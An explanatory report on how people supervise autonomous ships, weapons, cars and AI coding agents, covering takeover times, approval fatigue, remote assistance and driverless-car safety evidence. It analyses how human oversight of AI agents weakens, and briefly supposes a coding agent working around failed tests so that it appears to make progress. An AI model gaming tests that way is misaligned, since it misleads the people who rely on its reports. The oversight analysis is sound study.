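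People remain part of the fallback in every mode. A human master is always responsible for the ship, even when working from an office ashore, and must have the means to intervene. Remote operators and crew who manage the ship should always be ready to take over its autonomous functions. Working from a late draft of the code, Friedman (2026) argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that this requirement seems to contradict the code's definition of autonomy as operation without human intervention.

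The contradiction largely disappears if autonomy describes a function instead of the whole ship. A navigation system can choose a course without help while a person can still overrule it, just as someone on the loop can interrupt a coding agent that no longer asks permission. Friedman's point applies more strongly to the idea of a ship that needs nobody. The code does not allow for such a ship, so even its most autonomous ships are unlike a Level 4 car, whose passengers never have to be ready to drive.

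The master also might not be able to intervene in time. Da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a company names a responsible person who lacks the information, time or authority to act. Da Luz wants trials to include poor connections and attempts to override the ship under time pressure, because counting uneventful voyages would not show whether the fallback works.

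The IMO's code for ships with little or no human crew is still voluntary. It took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026, and the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

### Weapons

American policy on autonomous weapons uses unnumbered categories. The Pentagon first issued its directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and a revised edition, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, took effect in January 2023. It defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

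A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it; the directive calls such a weapon *operator-supervised*. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, so a missile that steers itself for many miles towards a ship is semi-autonomous if a person chose the ship. A drone could take off, navigate and land by itself without being an autonomous weapon, so the directive leaves out most of what SAE would count.

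The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies before the 2023 revision, points out that the policy never required a "human in the loop" either. To develop such a weapon, a military organisation must pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption, and the revision kept this approach.

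As a fallback, the 2023 edition requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area to end the attack or seek further input from its operator. Ending the attack is comparable to a vehicle pulling over, but it is a safeguard only while the weapon can still turn away. Seeking input requires a working communication link.

These definitions may soon change more often. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, says that people routinely confuse the semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous categories, and recommends tighter wording instead of a new policy.

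CSIS argues for a larger change to the definition, which would treat the *kill chain*, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a single weapon system. One program might identify vehicles in satellite images, another rank them as targets and a third assign a drone to each. If nobody checks what passes between the programs, the chain as a whole selects and attacks targets, even though no single machine in it does both.

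## How people supervise vehicles and software agents

A safeguard that depends on a person works only if the person notices the problem, understands it and still has time to act. People supervise vehicles and software agents in seven main ways, which differ in what the person can see and how much time they have to respond.

| Form of supervision | What the person sees | How long they have | Common failure |
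|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | The road, or a running log of actions | As long as the hazard allows | Attention drifts |
| Takeover on request | A light, sound or vibration | Seconds | The person reacts too late or badly |
| Approval of each step | One proposed action | Usually no limit | The person approves without reading |
| Interruption | Work in progress | Until the harmful step is complete | Nobody is looking |
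| Questions from the system | A question and some context | Usually no limit | The system does not know that it should ask |
| Remote assistance | Camera images and a request | Usually seconds | A wrong answer, or too many requests at once |
| Shutdown | An alarm or an obvious fault | Seconds to minutes | It comes too late, or stopping does harm |

Most systems combine several forms of supervision. A programmer may approve some of a coding agent's steps, answer its questions and interrupt it during other steps.

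### Continuous watching

The driver of a Level 2 car sees the road, the mirrors and a few symbols on the dashboard. The system gives no warning of mistakes it does not detect.

People are bad at this kind of job. Long before such cars went on sale, Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, using process plants and aircraft as examples. Engineers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of the work as they can, then leave the operators with whatever they could not work out how to automate. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

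The half-hour figure does not transfer directly to driving, because more happens on a road than on a control panel. But the car already handles ordinary traffic, so the driver is watching for its rare mistakes. After the system has worked well for months, the driver has little reason to expect one. Improving a Level 2 system can therefore make it harder to supervise.

Experiments are somewhat reassuring about drivers who are paying attention. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how quickly people resume driving and estimated an average, in otherwise similar conditions, of 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above. However, almost all the studies used simulators, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. The difference is weak evidence about whether a commuter still watches the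 road after six months with the same system.

Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm has failed. Another traditional remedy is to make operators write down readings at intervals, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A car that checks for a hand on the steering wheel has a similar weakness, because a driver can keep a hand there while thinking about something else.

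Continuous watching suits software agents even less, because a coding agent can edit several files in the time its user needs to read one change. Bainbridge saw the same problem with fast industrial computers, whose decisions no operator could check in real time. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, unless the designers slow the computer down and make it use methods a person can follow. Checking also takes effort. In one experiment Bainbridge describes, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

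### Takeover on request

Zhang and colleagues measured take-over time from the car's request (or from the event itself if there was no request) until the person braked, steered or pressed a button. Their 129 studies had 4,556 participants and produced 520 average times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

Much of that range comes from what the person was doing and how urgent the situation was. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to separate these effects. Its baseline is an urgent, audible request at Level 3 or above, made to someone who is looking at a screen or page with empty hands and has no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows changes one condition from the baseline.

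| Condition | Estimated average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
| Other road users to take into account | 2.58 s |
| No audible request | 2.66 s |
| Device in the person's hands | 2.71 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

The effects multiply in this model. Holding a device raises the time by about 26%, and having to consider other road users raises it by about 20%, so together they raise it from 2.15 to about 3.25 seconds (2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20). A car at 100 km/h travels about 90 metres in that time.

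In the low-urgency case, participants took nearly 20 seconds on average to respond because the car gave them a 60-second countdown, so the delay doesn't mean they were incapable of acting sooner. Earlier reviews summarised by Zhang and colleagues found that people with more time took longer and drove better afterwards. According to one review, less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds was adequate.

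These results support one part of SAE's case for Level 3, that a typical person who is awake and hears a clear warning starts to act within a few seconds, even after looking at a phone. The results are much weaker evidence that the role is safe. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that the analysis covered average times, so some individuals could have taken much longer, and that crashes happen in those unusual cases. In the studies that reported both the average and the spread, the groups with longer average times also varied more. The analysis also measured how soon people acted, not how well, so a driver who grabbed the wheel after two seconds and swerved into the next lane would be counted as having taken over quickly.

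Bainbridge gives two reasons to expect people to perform poorly when they take over from automation. First, someone who has to act at once has no time to learn what the system is doing, whereas plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Second, manual skill fades without use, but people often have to take over when something unusual has happened and they need more skill than normal. A driver who relied on automation for every commute might first have to drive again in a snowstorm.

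People in the experiments responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over, so practice helps. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators. Airlines can train pilots in simulators, but the buyer of a Level 3 car may get no practice before the first real request to take over.

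### Approval of each step

Requiring approval removes the time pressure, because the agent waits for an answer, but waiting can delay the work. A user who starts a long job and goes to lunch may return to find that the agent stopped at its first request, which is a good reason to turn on auto-approve.

The approver may also stop reading the requests. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar requests. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. Both can lead someone to approve a bad request, but they have different remedies. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but someone who trusts the agent too much might approve a bad request even when rested and asked only once.

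The high approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code users is consistent with both problems but proves neither, because most of a competent agent's requests deserve approval. A better test would be to plant obviously wrong requests among the genuine ones, prevent them from taking effect, and count how many users approve them. Designers would have to do this sparingly. Bainbridge warns that deliberately making a system fail more often to keep operators alert would teach them not to trust it.

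Approval also requires the person to know enough to judge the request. A programmer can usually tell what a short command does, but someone building a website with no coding experience may not. Their approval then shows only that they want the work to continue.

### Interruption

A user who lets an agent run can still watch its work and stop it. They see a stream of completed and current actions, and must intervene before a harmful one takes effect. They may have a fraction of a second to stop a file from being deleted, or several minutes if the agent is slowly pursuing a bad idea.

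The fullest evidence on how people use this freedom comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). One part of the study used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build its models into their own software. A *tool call* is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link the calls into whole tasks. The other part used Claude Code, where the company could follow a session from start to finish.

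| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Length of a turn at the 99.9th percentile | Claude Code | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions on full auto-approve | Claude Code | About 20% for newer users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% after about 10 sessions, around 9% for more experienced users |
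| Calls with some human involvement | Public API | 73% |
| Calls with at least one apparent safeguard | Public API | 80% |
| Calls that appear irreversible | Public API | 0.8% |

A *turn* runs from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Most turns are so short that the user is probably still at the keyboard. The increase to 45 minutes is in the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, so it describes the most ambitious uses rather than ordinary ones. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that the models' ability was not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent or given it harder jobs. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

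Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model could do the same work with the same freedom in half the time, and its shorter turns would make it look less autonomous.

Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently from newcomers, but not necessarily less, since newcomers who check each action beforehand rarely need to interrupt. This is plausible, especially for software, where a programmer can run tests and compare versions before release. Checking the result may be a better use of the programmer's time than approving dozens of small edits.

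The data do not establish this, however, because the auto-approve and interruption figures are averages for everyone with a given amount of experience. The people who turned on auto-approve may not be the same people who interrupt. In principle, one group could have stopped paying attention while another, still approving each step, interrupted more. Users who dislike the agent also tend to leave, so those who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

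Interruption rates also leave out some of the newcomers' supervision. A newcomer who rejects a proposed command has corrected the agent without interrupting it. When that person later switches to auto-approve and interrupts instead, the interruption rate rises even if they correct the agent no more often than before. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

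In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to give Claude missing technical context or a correction, 17% because it was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions were therefore ordinary collaboration or impatience, and few of the listed reasons involve catching a dangerous action. The study also has no count of the errors that users missed, which is needed to judge whether their supervision worked.

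Experienced users may also turn on auto-approve because of approval fatigue: they are tired of clicking "yes". This could still improve supervision if they use the time saved to review finished work, but it would weaken supervision if they use it for something unrelated. The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't generally stopped monitoring the agent, though it doesn't show that they check at the right moments.

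In the API sample, people had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People therefore give the least step-by-step attention to the work that is hardest to check, which is a concern unless someone reviews it later.

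### How far the figures can be trusted

Claude made the classifications in Anthropic's study, including whether a person was involved, how risky an action was and whether it could be undone. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data, but they checked the method against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

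The 73% figure could also be too low, because a customer's staff might review an agent's work in a separate program that Claude could not see from the tool call. The figure is therefore better understood as an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the call, rather than on all human review.

The sample counts calls rather than tasks, so a programming job with 200 small edits counts 200 times and an agent's single large payment counts once. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and supervision habits that work for code may fail in medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it. Some calls came from tests, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest, such as attempts to steal passwords or keys, were security evaluations.

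The 0.8% figure amounts to about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions in the sample alone. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer. The figure does not measure how serious these actions were, and one disastrous payment could matter more than thousands of harmless emails.

Later figures are harder to compare. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026, and found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, long enough for approving to become a habit. The February figures also predate Anthropic's decision in August to make auto mode the default on most plans. Users previously chose to turn on auto-approve after some experience, but many newcomers now start without step-by-step approval, so a high rate of automatic approval no longer indicates trust built up over time.

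Google DeepMind has published a figure for finished work rather than single actions. About 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). This figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 73%. If an agent makes 50 tool calls to produce one change and a programmer corrects it once, the programmer has contributed to 100% of the changes but only 2% of the calls. DeepMind's figure also counts a programmer who rewrote half the code the same as one who added a single instruction.

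Anthropic argues from its study that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that people should instead be able to monitor agents and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells an agent that is more useful with fewer approvals. But routine approval does have weaknesses, and Bainbridge, who had no such interest, reached a similar view of forced record-keeping. The argument is weakest for the few actions that nobody can undo, because intervening afterwards doesn't help and a single well-timed approval request adds little burden.

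### Questions from the system

An agent can also stop itself to ask the user a question, often with a few options to choose from. The user can usually take as long as they like to answer. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
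| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude also generated these categories, from 500,000 completed turns. The largest group fits the rule that an agent should ask when a wrong guess would cause more trouble than a question. Requests for missing access are different because the agent cannot continue without it, so stopping takes no judgement.

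Claude asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the number of questions. That number also omits the failures that matter most, because an agent that is confidently wrong does not stop to ask.

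Lassiter and Bent describe research in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they did not know how much it would do in response. The researchers called this "prompt gambling". The agent would reduce this uncertainty by asking a question that states what it plans to do next, but not by asking only for a missing detail.

### Remote assistance

A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat sends requests to a human assistant in an office, who sees images from the car along with each specific request. These range from simple tasks, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, to complicated ones, such as finding a path around an obstacle.

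Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most detailed public staffing figures. In February 2026 the company had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each request from a car goes to an assistant who is free and has the right training, and the exchange usually lasts seconds. No assistant watches a particular car or group of cars. About half of the assistants are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. A US-based team handles the hardest cases, such as collisions.

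Waymo has about one remote assistant for every 43 cars. Human Progress contrasts this with China, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three cars before relaxing the rule, and sees it as evidence that Waymo's cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. Waymo does have too few assistants for them to be driving the cars remotely. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were making more than 400,000 paid trips a week, which leaves at most about 106 seconds of staff time per trip. But that is enough time for ten answers of ten seconds each on every trip, so the staffing level alone cannot show how often the cars need help.

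Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American developers of driverless vehicles how often their staff intervene, and all of them declined to say, according to its March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo did state that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before anyone answers. The number of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people, but Waymo could publish the number of answers that changed what a car did.

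The companies also differ in what their staff may do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, does not allow remote driving. If nobody answers a request, the lorry has to stay safe by itself, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Tesla's letter to Markey, published with Aurora's, says Tesla's operators may take direct control as a last resort. They can do so only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. In SAE's terms, this is remote driving rather than remote assistance. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

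Delay matters less for advice than for remote driving. Waymo's signals typically take 150 milliseconds one way to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 metres in the longer time, which would be a serious handicap for someone steering it remotely. The delay usually matters little when an assistant is advising a stationary car, and Waymo says its cars' requests for advice are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time. When one of its cars struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, the car braked on its own. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

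A wrong answer from a human assistant can do more damage than a slow one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Waymo says its cars can reject unsafe advice, but this one accepted it.

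Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of overseas staff, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. The Austin case does not support that objection, because the assistant was in Michigan. It is better evidence for Koopman's argument, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), that a robotaxi and its remote assistants must be acceptably safe in combination. Koopman goes too far in calling the assistants "remote drivers", since by SAE's definitions most of them only advise. But the car in Austin passed a school bus because an assistant answered "No", so their advice clearly affects the service's safety.

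### When every car asks at once

A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) reported to California's utilities regulator that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Answers took longer, and some cars stood at dark junctions, adding to the congestion.

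An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. If 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 800 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and send a request each time, 400 requests arrive each minute. The backlog then grows by 260 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than 18 minutes for an answer.

The cars crossed many junctions with dark signals without asking a person. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Waymo says that not all of these stops were at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary traffic. The cars drove away by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and staff had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move.

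Each car was behaving cautiously, and one car waiting for confirmation is a minor nuisance. The trouble arose because many cars needed confirmation for the same reason and depended on the same people to give it. Agents that share a human approver could fail in the same way. If a website that hundreds of agents use changes its login page, they may all ask for help within minutes, and the approver will either fall behind or start approving requests without checking them.

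Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to notify the cars that an area has lost power so that they send fewer requests. Both measures are sensible, but they address only blackouts, and a future surge in requests may have another cause.

Remote assistance also has the same weakness as an agent's questions, because a car that does not detect a problem will not request help. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. More assistants would not prevent such errors unless the cars first detected a problem. The size of the recall also shows how much the fleet has grown since February, so the ratio of one assistant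 to 43 cars may be out of date.

### Shutdown

Stopping the system is the last resort, and how well it works depends on how much time there is. For industrial processes, Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown if it is simple and cheap. A person can shut the process down if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Systems such as an aircraft in flight are harder to stop, because the crew have to stabilise them first.

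A driverless car mostly fits the automatic case, since it can pull over without waiting for anyone. Software agents fall into all of these groups. An agent summarising reports can stop at any moment, but one halfway through a database migration is more like the aircraft. The user may not know whether the agent can safely stop. They also have to be present to step in, which is likely during a 45-second turn but much less likely during a 45-minute one.

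People can miss the right moment to stop even when they are watching. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm, nearly an hour after requests surged. It still had to park the cars or return them to their depots through streets with no working signals. More generally, Bainbridge explains that automatic control can delay intervention by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the fault until it is beyond control. A coding agent that works around each failed test may likewise appear to make progress until little of the original design is left. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously.

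People can shut down part of what a system does and leave the rest running. AFP's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that Waymo temporarily restricted its freeway driving in November, after California barred its cars from freeways. The company could keep its cars on city streets because freeways are a clearly defined part of their domain. The owner of a general-purpose agent can similarly withdraw its access to a bank account and still let it read email, but this works only if removing a permission disables whatever is at fault.

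## How driverless vehicles are tested

A driverless car has nobody on board to correct its mistakes, so its developer needs good evidence that it is safe before removing the driver. Driving suits statistical testing because the task changes little from one trip to the next, miles measure exposure, and police records show how often human drivers crash. The main obstacle is that serious crashes are rare.

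### The zero-failure calculation

By 2015, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes. That was too little driving to compare their injury or death rates with those of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving would be enough in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation.

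The simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. If *F* is the probability of a death in any one mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. Suppose *n* is large enough that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. If the fleet does so, testers can say with 95% confidence that its cars are no more dangerous than human drivers.

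For any confidence level *C*, the required distance is therefore the one at which (1 − *F*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *F*) = ln(1 − *C*). When *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, so:

miles = −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance. The distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, divided by the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. If the fleet had one death during the test, it would have to drive about 435 million miles.

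Other questions need even more driving, unless testers count something more common than deaths.

| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
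| The rate is 20% below the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving before launch. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but mostly while running a taxi service, so this evidence came too late to inform the decision to launch.

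### Evidence that takes fewer miles

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can produce useful injury figures within a few million miles. Airbag deployments are also frequent enough to count and are a fairly objective sign of a hard impact. Using either measure as a substitute for deaths assumes that a system that prevents injuries also prevents deaths. This is plausible, but fatal crashes have a different mix of causes. In the figures Kalra and Paddock cite, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, which favours robotaxis, but a rare software error at high speed could count against them.

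Developers can also stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in 1% of such cases. Testers would need to drive about 100 million miles on real roads to see ten failures, but only about 1,000 runs in simulation. To turn the simulated result into a crash rate, they must know how often the situation occurs on real roads, and the simulated child must behave like a real one.

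Waymo has replayed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one driver with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is good evidence that the software avoids human mistakes. These simulations cannot reveal mistakes that only a computer would make, because records of human crashes don't contain them.

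Independent testers can stage scenarios too. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also uncovered dangerous situations that the system was not previously known to have trouble with. Failures this frequent appear quickly, so scenario tests are good at ruling out a bad system, but it is much harder to confirm that a good one has no rare faults.

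Developers also limit risk by removing the safety driver in stages. They start with a trained person at the wheel, then run driverless cars in a small area, and expand if the results are good. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence of the car's own safety, because they measure how safe the car and the person are together.

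### Why disengagement counts mislead

A *disengagement* occurs when an automated system stops driving during a test, either because the safety driver takes over or because the system hands back control. Companies testing in California have reported these events to the state, but the distance their cars drive between disengagements may not be a reliable way to rank them.

How often safety drivers take over depends on their instructions as well as on how well the car drives. Suppose two companies test identical cars on identical streets. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so ten times in 1,000 miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash seems likely, and they take over once in the same distance. The second company's takeover rate looks ten times better, but its testing is more dangerous. Either company could also lower its rate by moving to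 quieter streets. The rate is no help in judging a driverless service, because nobody on board can take over.

Engineers can still learn from a disengagement by simulating the next few seconds without the driver's intervention to see whether the car would have hit anything. The number of simulated collisions is more informative than the number of disengagements, though its accuracy depends on how well the simulation predicts what other road users would have done.

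Early crash counts were also hard to interpret. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study of Californian reports, found that the automated car was at fault in only one of twelve accidents. Monthly accidents rose and fell with the miles each company drove (a correlation of 0.73), so a company could have more crashes just because it tested more.

### What a safety case contains

Since no single test is enough, developers combine their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo has published an outline of its safety case, whose main claim is that its driverless service has an "absence of unreasonable risk". To support this claim, the company describes the system, groups the possible hazards, and sets acceptance criteria. It then compares its test results with those criteria. The tests cover the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and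 how the company operates the service.

In a hypothetical example, one part of such an argument supports the claim that the cars can cross junctions safely when the traffic lights have no power.

| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car recognises a dark signal | Recorded images from many junctions, by day and night |
| It gives way correctly | Simulated junctions and track tests with other vehicles |
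| It does not block traffic while waiting for advice | A test in which hundreds of cars request help at once |

A developer that left out the last row could have strong evidence for the other rows and still be unprepared for a city-wide power cut, like the one that delayed Waymo's cars in San Francisco. A safety case therefore depends on a complete list of hazards, but the company that writes the list wants to launch the product. Outside reviewers can look for omissions, and crash records can show whether the safety case was right.

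Waymo uses the safety case to judge whether a new version is safe enough before releasing it, and checks that judgement against crash data afterwards. It does not treat a crash rate lower than human drivers' as proof that its cars are safe enough.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The comparison includes every relevant crash, regardless of fault. The figures below cover the 271.3 million miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the approximate 95% intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human crash rate is exact.

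| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Injury crashes were 93% less frequent for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The reduction was 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions, which made up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The IIHS study suggests a reason for the smaller reduction. In two-vehicle collisions of this kind, the Waymo car was usually the one in front, and careful driving does less to prevent being hit from behind.

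The serious-injury figure is the least certain because it depends on only three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks one as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would double Waymo's rate, though the reduction would still be about 90%.

In an independent check, Teoh and colleagues took 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and excluded incidents such as scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park. Three researchers then read descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met or might have met that standard, and 64 of these crashes involved a driverless Waymo.

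Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%). The judgements were subjective, but Teoh and colleagues counted the "maybe" cases against Waymo. Their data were too sparse for some comparisons, such as in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate but was based on only two Waymo crashes.

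### How fair is the human benchmark?

Comparing the crash rates of automated and conventional cars can be badly misleading without adjusting for differences in reporting. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covered 2014 to 2017, found that automated cars drove about 42,000 miles per crash and conventional cars about 500,000. But companies had to report even a scratched bumper, while many human drivers do not report much worse crashes.

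Researchers have to correct for such differences, and their choices affect the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles of human driving, while the IIHS benchmark from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Applying this correction to the IIHS figure raises it to only about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo gives extra weight to the busy districts where its cars operate, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area. In Phoenix, the same correction raises the IIHS figure from 1.33 to 1.96, almost the same as Waymo's 1.95.

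Waymo's vehicles had 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco than Waymo's own benchmark, and 76% fewer than IIHS's.

About half of the driverless Waymos in IIHS's sample of reportable crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. This somewhat lowers Waymo's injury figures, but it cannot explain the similar fall in airbag deployments, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. Newer cars are also safer than old ones, but the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models.

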